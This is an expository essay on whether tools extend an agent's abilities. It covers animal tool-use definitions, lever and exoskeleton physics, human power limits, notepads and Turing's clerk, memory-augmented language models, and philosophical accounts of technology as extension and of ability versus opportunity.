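# Do Tools Extend Agency? Toolmaking, the Extended Mind and the Limits of the Body

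## What is a tool, and in what senses could it extend an agent?

People and some other animals use tools to do things their bodies could not do alone. In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, the philosopher Brey (2000) gives the example of someone who wants an apple hanging some ten feet above her in a tree she cannot climb. She cannot get it with only her own body and wits, but she can once she finds a long stick. Brey says the stick extends her "action horizon".

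Philosophers, anthropologists and neuroscientists mostly agree on what happens in such a case but disagree about how to describe it. Perhaps the woman has in some sense grown, so that what now acts is a woman plus a stick. Perhaps she is the same as before but has gained an ability. Or perhaps nothing about her has changed and only her circumstances have improved, as they would have if the wind had bent the branch down to her.

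An agent is a being that does things in order to bring something about, and agency is the capacity to do so. A boulder that rolls downhill and flattens a fence has an effect but is not an agent. The unaided body is an organism with its own limbs, senses and brain but no external instrument. Because this includes the brain, mental arithmetic is the work of the unaided body, but arithmetic on paper is not. Brey calls the faculties that a person can control at will, from jaws and hands to conscious thought, her "original means" of carrying out her intentions. His extension thesis is that every artifact adds to these means.

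The description matters because people easily infer that a creature cannot bring about a result if it requires more reach, strength, precision or memory than the creature's body can supply. This is the bodily-limit argument. In the case of the apple, applying it means comparing the length of an arm with the height of a branch. Applied to a whole species, it would let a biologist use the species' anatomy to determine the limit of what it could ever achieve.

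### Defining tool use

Heersmink (2021), in *Varieties of Artifacts*, starts from the Oxford Dictionary's definition of a tool as "a handheld device that aids in accomplishing a task". "Device" suggests that somebody made the object, but the stick under the apple tree need not have been made by anyone. Heersmink calls natural objects that people use in this way "naturefacts". Researchers who study animal behaviour generally count such objects as tools. They define a tool, roughly, as an external object that an agent manipulates to affect something else.

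That rough definition involves a user, a tool and a target, with the user affecting the target with the tool. In *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, Dani and Ramsey (2025) find the same three roles in the early definitions from the 1960s and 1970s. The woman is the user, the stick is the tool and the apple is the target. When a climber pulls herself up by a knob of rock, only two of these roles are filled, because she uses the rock but does not apply it to anything, so the knob is not a tool. One individual can be both user and target, as when a horse scratches its own back with a stick.

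Toolmaking is altering or combining objects so that they serve as tools, and it includes using one tool to make another. The woman uses a tool when she picks up the stick and swings it, and she makes one if she first snaps off the side twigs so that it will pass between the branches. In *Animal Tool Behavior* (2011), a standard catalogue of such behaviour, Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Benjamin Beck require a structural change in the object, so merely turning it round does not qualify, as Pilotti points out in a 2011 review of the book.

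Most researchers have worked from Beck's 1980 definition of tool use, which has four conditions. The animal uses an unattached object from its surroundings, outside its own body. It does so to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. It holds or carries the tool during use or just before. And it is responsible for orienting the tool properly and effectively.

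In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, the computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007) looked for cases that these conditions misclassify. In one, a bucket of food sits at the bottom of a tube, and a string with a hook on its end is attached to the rim. A bird takes the string in its beak, swings the hook under the bucket's handle and pulls. This fails Beck's first condition because the string is attached, although it looks like tool use and would count if the hook were loose. In another, a chimpanzee finds a researcher's lost hat and puts it on. By the letter of the definition this is tool use, because wearing the hat alters the chimpanzee's own condition. A third case is a wild gorilla that poked a stick into the water it was wading through, apparently to test the depth. Nearly everyone calls that tool use, although the gorilla was not trying to alter the water or the bottom.

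St. Amant and Horton's own definition requires the user to control a "freely manipulable external object" with one of two goals. The first is to alter the physical properties of a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction", such as a blow or a scrape; setting one thing on top of another and leaving it there is not enough. The second is to mediate the flow of information between the user and its environment, or between the user and other organisms. This definition includes the hook and the gorilla's stick but excludes the hat. However, its terms are themselves hard to define. St. Amant later admitted on Oxford University Press's blog that the new definition was no simpler than Beck's, and wondered whether wasps have goals.

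Shumaker, Walkup and Beck made a smaller change to the definition in 2011. They allowed an attached object to count as a tool if the user can manipulate it, which includes the hook on its string. They also decided that carrying the object is not enough. The user must hold and directly manipulate it, but can do so at any time before use, not only just before.

### Six test cases

A hammer counts as a tool under every version of the definition. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a stone holds the stone, aims it and uses it to break something else. St. Amant and Horton think it would be hard to deny that this is tool use even if the stone slips from the animal's grasp on the way down and still hits the nut. They would also count it as tool use when a vulture drops a stone at an egg and misses, because the goal is clear enough.

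Some wrasses, which are reef fish, use a particular rock as a fixed anvil, pounding shellfish against it to break them open. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013) observe in *A Tool for Every Job* that all three definitions exclude this behaviour because the fish does not manipulate the rock. A sea otter makes virtually the same movements when it floats with a stone on its body and pounds a shell against the stone, but on their reading it is a tool user under both of the newer definitions. They add that one could argue the line between the two animals only reflects the limits of the wrasse's anatomy. Their own definition drops the distinction between attached and unattached objects.

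A spider's web raises a different difficulty, because the material comes out of the spider. The New Guinea ladder-web spider builds a web more than 130 times as long as its own body, which Hansell, in *Bird Nests and Construction Behaviour*, describes as a huge extension of the animal's capture range beyond the tips of its limbs. An ordinary web fails Beck's test because it hangs from fixed supports while the spider waits for something to hit it. An older definition, by the biologist John Alcock, also excludes webs because the animal manufactures them internally. The ogre-faced spider, however, makes a small web, holds it and catches passing prey with it, like a person using a fishing net. Crain and colleagues think this seems to fit both newer definitions, unless silk counts as part of the spider rather than an external object. So even defining tool use may require first deciding where the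 body stops.

Most writers want to exclude birds' nests from the definition of a tool, but for different reasons. Beck excluded them because they are attached. St. Amant and Horton do so because a bird adding twigs only sets up a static arrangement. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck put nests in a separate category, "construction", for linked objects that form a lasting whole which the user does not hold or manipulate in its entirety. Dani and Ramsey object that, on this reasoning, hunting with a spear or a bow is tool use, but hunting with a rifle is construction, like nest building, because the hunter does not directly manipulate the bullet.

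Hansell doubts that nests should be treated separately from tools. He has argued that tool use in birds involves no more complex manipulation than nest building and merits no special status. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, reply that a great many birds build with sticks but very few use tools, and that the Goffin's cockatoo, which does use tools, has no nest-building ancestry. Their reply counts against the idea that one behaviour grew out of the other, but it does not settle whether a nest does something for a bird like what a tool does.

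A road fails all three definitions, since nobody picks it up or wields it. Brey still counts it among a person's external means because it gets travellers to places they could not otherwise reach, even though no human organ does anything like what a road does.

Brey also counts people as extensions. He imagines a landlord who cannot work out how much rice he needs for his fields, so he hires an expert to do the calculation and then labourers to do the planting. Brey treats the expert as an extension of the landlord's mental abilities and the labourers as extensions of his physical ones. Alcock's definition of tool use admits only inanimate objects as tools, but Beck's and the two newer ones do not rule out living things. An adult macaque that holds up an infant to ward off an attacker is using the infant as a tool, both for St. Amant and Horton and for Shumaker and his co-authors. The hired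 planter differs from the infant because the landlord does not hold him, and he controls his own movements. St. Amant and Horton left open whether cases in which one animal works on another through a third count as tool use.

These choices greatly affect how many species count as tool users. Crain and colleagues reviewed 100 publications on tool use and found 18 different definitions, with fewer than half of the publications clearly citing the one they used. A narrower concept, "tooling", covers only cases in which an animal grasps an object and, while holding it, uses it to produce a mechanical effect on a target. According to *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, nearly two-thirds of the genera that count as tool users do not count as toolers. Definitions still varied widely in October 2026, when the cognitive biologist Alice Auersperg discussed the variation with the podcast host Cooperrider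 (2026) in *Island of the tool users*.

The exact boundary of tool use matters less when we ask what an agent can achieve. A chimpanzee that stacks two boxes and climbs up to a piece of fruit is using tools under Beck's definition but not under St. Amant and Horton's, and it gets the fruit either way.

### Four meanings of "extension"

The word "extension" is common in this literature. Jane Goodall defined tool use in 1970 as the use of an object as a "functional extension of mouth or beak, hand or claw". Hansell applies the word to the reach of a web. Brey applies it to anything that adds to a person's means, but he also writes that a blind man experiences his cane as a direct extension of himself, an integral part of his body. These are different claims, and at least four of them need separate names.

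The achievement claim is that an agent can achieve results with the tool that it could not achieve as well, or at all, without the tool. Brey's apple is an example.

The action claim is that an agent's action extends to the far end of the tool. On this view, the woman strikes the apple's stem ten feet up. The alternative is that she moves her arms, at her own height, and the stick moves and the apple falls as a consequence. Movement scientists have a related concept, the "end effector", which is the part of a system that interacts with the environment. Dani and Ramsey explain that when someone wields a tool, the end effector becomes the end of the tool instead of the end of the body.

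According to the body claim, the tool becomes part of the user's body. On the weaker reading, the user's brain treats the tool as it treats a limb, or the tool feels like one. On the stronger reading, the tool really is a body part while it is in use.

The mind claim is that a tool can become part of the user's mind. Its best-known form, the extended mind thesis, holds that some objects outside the body are literally parts of a person's mind. The usual candidates are things that hold information, such as notebooks.

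The achievement claim can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the woman has never used a stick for anything like this, and she throws it. It hits the branch and the apple drops. She has done something her bare body could not, so the achievement claim holds. Yet we can consistently say that her action ended when the stick left her hand, and that the rest was flight and gravity. The stick was not part of her body when it struck, since it was some ten feet away, and Dani and Ramsey note that throwing does not shift the end effector from body to tool. Nor was the stick part of her mind, since it stored no information and did no reasoning, and she judged the distance by eye.

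## What do tools add to muscle and to memory?

The achievement claim is the least disputed of the four, since anyone can watch the apple come down, but how the tool makes the difference is less obvious. A crowbar adds no energy to what its user's muscles supply, and a notepad doesn't increase how much its owner can hold in her head. So it isn't quite right to suggest, as people often do, that a crowbar makes its user stronger or that a notepad improves its owner's memory. Some simple physics and mathematics are enough to explain what the two tools do instead.

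### Levers, bows and springs

In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance through which it acts. Suppose a load presses on the short end of a bar with a force of 2,000 newtons, about the weight of three adults, and a worker pushes down on the long end, which is ten times as far from the pivot. She needs only 200 newtons to lift the load, but for each metre she pushes her end down, the load rises only 0.1 metres. She does 200 × 1 = 200 joules of work, and the load gains 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 joules. The ratio of the two forces, here ten, is the lever's mechanical advantage. In practice the bar bends and rubs against the pivot, so slightly less work comes out than she puts in.

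To raise the load a full metre, she needs ten strokes, something to prop it up between strokes, and 2,000 joules. If the load were ten 200-newton blocks, she could lift them by hand, one at a time, with the same 2,000 joules. The lever matters because the load is in one piece. It gets her past the limit on how hard she can push at any one moment, but it doesn't increase the energy she can use in a day.

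A tool can also give up force to gain distance and speed. When the woman under the apple tree swings her stick, its tip moves further and faster than her hand but pushes less hard. A bicycle in high gear does much the same for a rider's feet.

A bow stores the user's work and releases it later, without adding any energy of its own. Muscles pull hardest when they shorten slowly, which makes it hard to throw something fast. An archer gets round this by drawing the string slowly. Suppose she takes one second to pull it back half a metre against an average force of 200 newtons. She stores 100 joules, working at a rate of 100 watts. If the bow releases that energy in a fiftieth of a second, it delivers 5,000 watts, about twice what a track cyclist can produce in a short burst. These are round numbers, and in a real bow some of the energy never reaches the arrow.

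Other tools help by cutting waste. A person who drags a sack along the ground spends most of her effort on friction, and a cart spares her most of that. Walking also wastes energy. In theory, walking on level ground at a steady speed takes no power, because on average the body neither rises nor speeds up. Collins, Wiggin and Sawicki (2015), in *Reducing the energy cost of human walking using an unpowered exoskeleton*, point out that all the energy people use for it is therefore wasted in a sense, and that most of the waste occurs in the muscles. A muscle burns energy whenever it pulls, even if nothing moves. The calf muscles do a lot of this kind of pulling. While the foot is on the ground, they hold the Achilles tendon as it stretches and recoils, rather like a clutch.

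Collins and colleagues built a light frame for each lower leg, with a spring running alongside the tendon. A ratchet engages the spring when the heel strikes the ground, holds it while it stretches and recoils, and releases it when the foot lifts so the toes can clear the floor. The device has no motor, battery or electronics, and weighs 0.4 to 0.5 kilograms per leg.

Nine healthy people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second while wearing a pair of spring devices. With a spring of medium stiffness, the energy they used for walking, beyond what they used for standing still, fell from 2.88 to 2.67 watts per kilogram of body weight. This 7.2% reduction is about what an average person gains by taking off a 4-kilogram backpack. With so few walkers the figure is uncertain, and anything from about 2% to 12% would fit the data. The reduction is nearer 5% if we include the energy used for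 standing. Stiffer springs helped less, and the stiffest gave no benefit, apparently in part because other muscles began working against the device.

The measurements also support the explanation. Electrical activity in the soleus, a calf muscle, fell by 22% midway through the time the foot was on the ground, and the calf muscles' average contribution to turning the ankle fell by 14%. From these figures, Collins and colleagues would have expected a 4–6% reduction in energy use. The exoskeleton adds no net work, so the walkers still supplied all the energy, and the team compares wearing it to having a more energy-efficient anatomy. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the metabolic energy of walking and running*, later applied the idea to the hip, with one unpowered device for both gaits.

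A powered exoskeleton works on a different principle, even when it looks similar. In *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking*, Mooney, Rouse and Herr (2014) tested one on seven people. It supplied an average of 26 watts of mechanical power to the ankles, so some of the work came from outside the body. Yet Collins and colleagues found that their springs saved about as much energy as powered devices had, so the size of a benefit is not enough to tell whether a tool has added energy or only saved it.

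### How little power a person has

All of these tools except the powered exoskeleton rely on the user for energy, and people cannot supply much. A fit and well-fed labourer can sustain about 75 watts for an eight-hour shift. That comes to 0.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 2-kilowatt kettle for 18 minutes. The blog Strata of the World (2018), reviewing a history of energy by Vaclav Smil, gives ranges of 70–150 watts for people doing manual labour, 250–550 for an ox and 500–850 for a horse. An elite cyclist can produce around 440 watts, but only for an hour or so.

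Training and food can raise these figures only up to a limit. *Even for elite athletes, the body's metabolism has its limits* (Science News, October 2025) reports on a study of 14 endurance athletes that helped to identify it. In events that last for months, the limit is a little below three times the resting metabolic rate, or roughly 240 watts for someone who burns 80 watts at rest. Subtracting the resting 80 watts leaves about 160 watts for activity. Muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy they use into mechanical work, so the athlete can produce at most about 40 watts of mechanical power, averaged over day and night.

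Human-powered aircraft show how much a designer can get out of such a small supply. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* 36 kilometres across the English Channel in almost three hours. According to Sinauer Associates' *Finding Power for Human-Powered Aircraft* (2016), even a very motivated pilot is unlikely to sustain more than 65–70% of his maximum rate of oxygen consumption for that long. The engineers had to design within this fixed limit. Their aircraft needed about 4.2 watts per kilogram of the pilot's weight, which only an unusually fit person can supply for three hours.

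A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then set out to fly more than three times as far, from Crete to the island of Santorini. Their aircraft, *Daedalus*, weighed 31 kilograms and had pedals that turned a large, slow propeller. The team estimated that the pilot would need to produce 3.0 to 3.5 watts per kilogram of body weight. In *The physiological limits of long-duration human power production* (1989), Bussolari and Nadel calculated that a 68-kilogram pilot would burn about 900 watts during steady flight. About 225 watts would reach the pedals, and he would have to shed the other 675 as heat, mostly by sweating.

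The team invited 26 of its 300 applicants to be tested. The athletes differed surprisingly in how efficiently they turned oxygen into work, with estimates ranging from 18% to nearly 34%. Two of them had almost the same maximum oxygen uptake, but at 70% of it one produced 3.31 watts per kilogram and the other 4.21. Fuel was also a problem, because at this level of effort the body uses up its stored carbohydrate within about three hours. Bussolari and Nadel describe a drink of glucose and salt that the team designed to replace what the pilot would lose. Four athletes tried it in simulated flights, which showed that a pilot could sustain 3.1 watts per kilogram for six hours.

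On 23 April 1988 the Greek cyclist Kanellos Kanellopoulos made the crossing. FAI (2016), the world air sports federation, lists the flight at 115.11 kilometres and 3 hours, 54 minutes and 59 seconds. He drank almost four litres on the way and showed no sign of tiring. Then a gust broke the tail and the aircraft came down in the sea, 7 metres from the shore according to MIT News. Guinness World Records still lists the flight as the longest under human power. At 225 watts, Kanellopoulos would have put a total of about 0.9 kilowatt-hours into the pedals, 50% more than our labourer produces in a shift.

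The engineers of *Daedalus* reduced the power needed for flight to a level that a very fit man can sustain for four hours. The aircraft added no energy of its own, so the same design helps some people much more than others. Evans, in *The human power plant*, considers an aircraft that needs 200 watts to cruise. A trained pilot who can reach 375 watts would be using 53% of his maximum and could fly for several hours. For an untrained pilot with a maximum of 225 watts, the figure is 89%, and he would have to land within minutes.

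### Energy from outside the body

When people harness energy from outside their bodies, their own strength no longer limits how much work they can do. They did this first with fire, and later with animals, water, wind and fuel. *Energy and Civilization* (Smil, 2017) puts rough medieval horizontal waterwheels at a few hundred watts, about the same as an ox, and the better vertical wheels of the seventeenth century at ten times that. A table from the University of Houston gives 12 horsepower, or about 9,000 watts, for an early eighteenth-century steam engine and 3.5 million horsepower, or about 2.6 billion watts, for the largest steam power plants of the twentieth century. Matching that output would take about 35 million labourers at 75 watts each.

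Fuel widens the gap further. In an 1827 handbook quoted in a University of Houston article, Dionysius Lardner reported that a steam engine in Cornwall had raised 125 million pounds by one foot on a single bushel of coal. That is about 170 million joules of work, which would take a labourer working at 75 watts 78 eight-hour days.

Power sources stronger than human muscle took a long time to dominate. Strata of the World reports that draught animals, though much stronger than people, never supplied even a fifth of the power people used for work, while human muscle supplied far more. A source's strength is therefore a poor guide to how much work a society gets from it, since animals must be fed and waterwheels need a river.

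Tools also differ in how much of the energy the user supplies. A worker with a lever supplies all the energy that goes into the load, while the operator of a motorised crane lifting the same load supplies only the small push that works the controls. She decides when the load goes up and where it comes down, but how much she can lift depends on the machine and its fuel, not on her strength.

### Why a notepad matters

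Writing on a notepad takes almost no energy, but it relieves a limit on memory. We can see how by imagining a simple device that reads a row of marks one at a time, from left to right, and has only a fixed number of internal states. A state is everything about the device's present condition that affects what it will do next. A turnstile, for instance, has two states, locked and unlocked.

No such device can always tell whether a row consists of some number of opening marks followed by the same number of closing marks, as in "((()))", when there is no limit on that number.

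Suppose a device with five states has read anywhere from zero to five opening marks. These are six cases, but there are only five states, so at least two of the cases must leave the device in the same state. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle. If those two cases are two opening marks and five, and the device then reads two closing marks, the right answer is yes in the first case and no in the second. But the device started from the same state both times and then read the same marks, so it must give the same answer in both cases, and one of its answers is wrong. The argument works for any fixed number of states *k*, because the numbers from zero to *k* make *k* + 1 cases.

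A notepad removes the limit. For each opening mark, the device writes a stroke on the pad, and for each closing mark it rubs one out. If there is no stroke left to rub out, or if an opening mark comes after a closing one, the answer is no. If the pad is blank when the row ends, the answer is yes. The device needs only three states: reading opening marks, reading closing marks, and failed. The count is on the pad, so the same three states work for a row of ten marks or ten million.

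This example shows that every fixed memory fails somewhere, and that a device with somewhere to write need not. But we should not make too much of it. A memory made of just 40 on–off switches has about a trillion states, so a person who counts in her head could check any row of marks that anyone would bother to write.

### Turing's clerk

Alan Turing based a general theory of calculation on a similar division between a person's limited memory and a supply of paper. The "computer" in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) is a person, in effect a clerk who writes symbols in the squares of an arithmetic book. Turing wanted to know what such a clerk could work out by following rules. He justified his definitions by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited".

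Turing simplified the page to a single strip of squares, a tape. The clerk has a finite stock of symbols and can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing's example is two long rows of nines, one of sixteen and one of fifteen, which nobody can tell apart at a glance. The clerk also has only a finite number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that he would confuse them. At each step he can change a symbol or shift his attention to a nearby square, and his state of mind may change as well. His action depends only on the symbols he is looking at and his state of mind at that moment.

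Turing thought that limiting the clerk's states of mind barely affects what the clerk can compute, because he can always make up for simpler states by writing more on the tape. Turing took this further by imagining a clerk who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets all about it. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note explaining how to go on. The note replaces the state of mind, so the next day he only needs to be able to read it, carry out one step and write the next note. Whether paper used in this way could be part of the clerk's mind is a separate question, which philosophers usually discuss through the imaginary case of Otto and his notebook.

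A machine can do everything this clerk does, with one internal configuration for each of his states of mind. Turing then showed how to build a single, universal machine that can do the work of all the others. Its set of configurations is fixed, but if its tape begins with a coded description of another machine, it will calculate whatever that machine would have calculated. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he applied this to people, writing that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who strictly follows the rules is in effect a universal machine. The same brain can carry out different kinds of calculation if the man has written instructions for each.

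Some problems cannot be solved by calculation, even with unlimited paper. Turing proved in his 1936 paper that no general procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing figures forever. He also admitted that any argument for his main thesis, that his machines cover everything we would naturally call calculation, must ultimately appeal to intuition.

### A multiplication on paper

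Ordinary arithmetic shows the same division of labour. To multiply 734 by 268 on paper, we multiply 734 by 8, then by 6, then by 2, write the three results in staggered rows and add them up. The three multiplications take nine small steps, one for each pair of digits.

| Digits read | Carry from the step before | Number in the head | Written down | Carry to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | none | 32 | 2 | 3 |
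| 3 × 8 | 3 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 × 8 | 2 | 58 | 58 | none |
| 4 × 6 | none | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 6 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 × 6 | 2 | 44 | 44 | none |
| 4 × 2 | none | 8 | 8 | none |
| 3 × 2 | none | 6 | 6 | none |
| 7 × 2 | none | 14 | 14 | none |

The rows are 5,872, then 4,404 shifted one place to the left, then 1,468 shifted two places. With the shifts included, these are 5,872, 44,040 and 146,800, which add up to 196,712.

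At each step of the multiplication, we have to keep in mind two digits, a carry, a result of at most two digits, and our place. This load doesn't grow with the length of the number, because the largest possible result is 9 × 9 plus a carry of 8, which is 89, so the next carry is again at most 8. If we also write down the carries, as many children learn to do, we only need to remember our place and the rule for continuing between steps. We also need the multiplication table and the method, but we learned those long ago and they are the same for every calculation.

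Without paper, we have to remember much more. Just before multiplying by the 2, we would have to remember the running total of 49,912 and the two original numbers, eleven digits in all, while working out 1,468. Some people can do this, but the number of digits grows with the size of the problem, so everyone will find some multiplications too long to do in their heads.

On paper, a longer problem takes more steps. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers requires 10,000 one-digit multiplications, but none is harder than those in the multiplication table. The addition stays easy too if we add each row to the running total as soon as we finish it, because the carry is then never more than 1. But it is harder to keep our place among so many digits. Turing noticed this problem when he imagined a mathematical paper so long that it had a Theorem 157767733443477. To be sure of finding the right theorem,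 a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil so as not to have to remember which they had checked.

A lever lets a worker raise a load she could not lift in one go by making many small pushes, and a notepad similarly lets a clerk solve a problem he could not hold in his head by taking many small steps. In both cases the user still does the work. A pocket calculator is closer to a crane, because it does the work for its user.

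Researchers have found parallel results for language models, which are computer programs that produce text piece by piece. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observes that a language model has a fixed number of states if it works deterministically and can read only a limited length of text. He connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read from and write to, and showed that the combination could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to the model itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a model's own output can serve as the memory if the number of written steps is unlimited. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a limited number of steps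 adds for transformers, the standard design for such models. A transformer that must answer at once can solve only a fairly small class of problems. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, it can imitate any finite-state device, which is impossible without the steps unless two classes of problems that most experts believe to be different are the same. With a polynomial number of steps, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) sums up the result, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The newest follow-up, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), examines when a transformer can do without written steps.

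### Paper, time and accuracy

The proofs about clerks and notepads assume that the paper never runs out. A real notepad has a finite number of squares, and each square can hold one of a finite number of symbols, so there are finitely many ways to fill it. A clerk who has one notepad and cannot get another is therefore still a device with a fixed, though enormous, number of states. Strictly speaking, the limit disappears only if he can always fetch another sheet.

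The proofs also set no limit on time. Long multiplication of two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 one-digit multiplications. At five seconds each, these would take about 14 hours, not counting the additions. Other problems need so many steps that nobody could finish them in a lifetime, however simple each step is.

Finally, the imaginary clerk never makes a mistake. If a real clerk gets one step in a thousand wrong, he will complete the nine steps in our table without an error about 99 times in 100, but his chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 22,000. In a long calculation, then, he may well make a mistake before he runs out of paper or time.

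Paper also helps with this, because the clerk can go back over what he has written. He can also do a quick check called casting out nines, adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 734 this gives 5 and for 268 it gives 7. Their product is 35, which reduces to 8, and 196,712 also reduces to 8, as it should. The check misses some mistakes, such as two digits written in the wrong order, but it catches any single wrong digit in the answer unless he wrote a 0 for a 9 or a 9 for a 0.

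## Do tools give their user new abilities or only new opportunities?

A lever and a notepad let people do more with the muscles and memory they already have. Philosophers of technology have long described this as an extension of the person, but they disagree about whether a tool extends her organs, what her organs do, her intentions, or her means of carrying them out. Most also assume that whatever the tool adds belongs to its user. Other philosophers, who study ability, have drawn distinctions that put this assumption in doubt.

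### Organs, functions and intentions

In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp published the first book to present itself as a philosophy of technology. According to Brey, Kapp thought that people unconsciously transfer the form and workings of their own bodies to the things they make. A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand together become a rake, an oar or a shovel. Kapp compared railways to blood vessels and telegraph cables to nerves. He thought that a tool meant to increase an organ's power has to take its shape from that organ.

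Brey's counterexamples are fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes, none of which looks much like any part of a person. Likening a net to webbed fingers would not save the theory, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. In *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, Steinert (2015) finds a better idea in the same book: people come to understand their bodies through their machines. William Harvey, for example, described the circulation of the blood after he thought of the heart as a mechanical pump. This may well be true of the history of anatomy, but it doesn't explain what a hook does for the person holding it.

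The media theorist Marshall McLuhan dropped the claim about shape. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he argued that every technology increases the power or speed of something people already do. Clothing adds to the skin's control of body heat, the wheel does the work of feet, and the telephone is a long-distance ear. (He also thought that each extension numbs the faculty it extends, or even amounts to a "self-amputation".)

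Electric light is Brey's counterexample to McLuhan. No human organ gives off even a modest amount of light, so a lamp has nothing to amplify. The same goes for explosives and electromagnets. Saying that a device copies an organ tells us almost nothing if we describe functions so loosely that an ionizer, which gives atoms an electric charge, resembles a hand because both "transform matter".

David Rothenberg, in *Hand's End* (1993), proposed that tools mainly extend our intentions. Steinert illustrates this with a farmer who puts up a scarecrow to save his crops from crows. In Rothenberg's terms, the farmer has thrust his intention out into the world. This account covers the lamp, since people do intend to see in the dark. But it is hard to say what the scarecrow has extended, since the farmer intends the same thing whether he puts one up, hires a boy to shout at the birds or stands in the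 field himself. Brey and Steinert find Rothenberg's talk of extended intentions obscure.

### Adding to a person's means

Brey's extension thesis avoids Rothenberg's difficulty because it is about a person's means, not her intentions. A lamp adds to its owner's means even though no human organ gives off light. So does a banknote, although its owner can buy things with it only because people have agreed to treat it as money.

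Brey then distinguishes two ways of adding to a person's means. An amplifying extension strengthens, adds to or takes over something an organ already does. A telescope is amplifying because it works with the eye to let a person see further than the eye could alone. A complementary extension does something no organ does, such as a lighter producing a flame.

Saws and pianos are harder to classify, because the user's hands are at work the whole time. Brey counts neither as amplifying. He argues that bare arms cannot saw, and that the piano does not enhance an existing capacity of the hands to make music. So a tool can work as closely with the body as a telescope does and still add something new.

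These answers depend on how we describe the job. Bare arms cannot saw wood, but they can divide a piece thin enough to snap. Steinert says that a knife and teeth have the same function because both cut. Brey rejected "transform matter" as too abstract a description, but "dividing wood" is much less abstract, and it is hard to see where he would draw the line. The distinction is useful for comparing a telescope with a lighter, but for a saw it may depend more on our choice of verb than on the saw itself.

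Steinert's main criticism of the extension thesis is that nothing could be a counterexample to it. Anything outside a person that helps her carry out an intention adds to her means by definition. This is as true of a horse or a hired labourer as of a hammer, so the thesis doesn't explain what is special about technology. Steinert therefore considers it uninteresting rather than false.

Steinert also asks which faculties a tool can extend, and how much an object must contribute before it counts as extending them. Sight is an easy case, but moral judgement is a harder one. A notebook plausibly adds to its owner's powers of imagination. A pacemaker keeps blood flowing to its owner's brain, and without it she might not think at all, but he doubts that anyone wants to call it an addition to her mental capabilities.

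In *Theorizing Technology and Its Role in Crime and Law Enforcement*, Brey (2017) amended his own account, which he still thought true but now considered incomplete, because nobody starts with only a body and a mind. Rocks, trees, roads and other people are nearly always around, and they are means too. A tool's value to someone therefore depends on what she could already use. For example, a long stick adds very little if a ladder is already leaning against the apple tree.

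Brey's amended account seems more accurate, but it is also broader. It includes languages, friendships, jobs and learned skills among the things that extend a person's means. A person takes a skill with her wherever she goes, while a rock stays behind when she walks away. We need to distinguish skills from objects like the rock if we want to know whether a tool gives its user an ability.

Lawson (2008) gives a narrower account in *An Ontology of Technology*. In his view, technical activity harnesses the intrinsic powers of material objects to extend human capabilities. A photocopier counts as a technical object because its construction enables it to make copies. A passport does not, because it gets its bearer across a border only if officials and governments recognize it. Lawson also excludes toys, because any skill a toy helps a child develop remains after the toy is gone. Someone who loses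 a technical object also loses the capability it provided, at least until they find a replacement.

Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, objects that the powers of a petrol engine are "intrinsic" only if we look at it briefly and in isolation. Over any longer period the engine needs fuel, repairs and people who know how to use it, all of which depend on social arrangements. He makes an exception for primitive tools, so his objection doesn't apply to the stick under the apple tree. But the owner of a modern machine can lose the capability while she still has the machine.

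Lawson's contrast with toys raises the question of how a capability can be the user's if it disappears with the tool. In *Technology and the extension of human capabilities*, Lawson (2010) writes that technology extends people's "extrinsic properties or powers", a phrase that Steinert quotes. An extrinsic property depends partly on what is around the thing that has it. For example, the tallest woman in a room may no longer be the tallest person there when someone taller walks in, even though her height hasn't changed.

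### The pianist without a piano

A concert pianist on a camping trip can play the piano, but she can't play us something now, because the nearest piano is forty miles away. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that a person has the ability, sometimes that he has the chance, and sometimes that he has both. This explains why the two claims about the pianist don't conflict.

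Philosophers have developed several versions of this distinction, mostly for debates about free will, where it matters whether a person could have acted differently. One version separates general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a well-trained tennis player who has only the general ability to serve when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball.

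Kadri Vihvelin draws the line somewhat differently, between narrow and wide abilities. As Clarke explains in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, a narrow ability to do something is "what it takes" to do it, which includes the skill or know-how and the physical and psychological capacity to use it at the time. A wide ability is a narrow ability plus the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. A guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if there is no guitar nearby, if the only guitar is in a closet that won't open, or if a bully will tackle her when she reaches for it.

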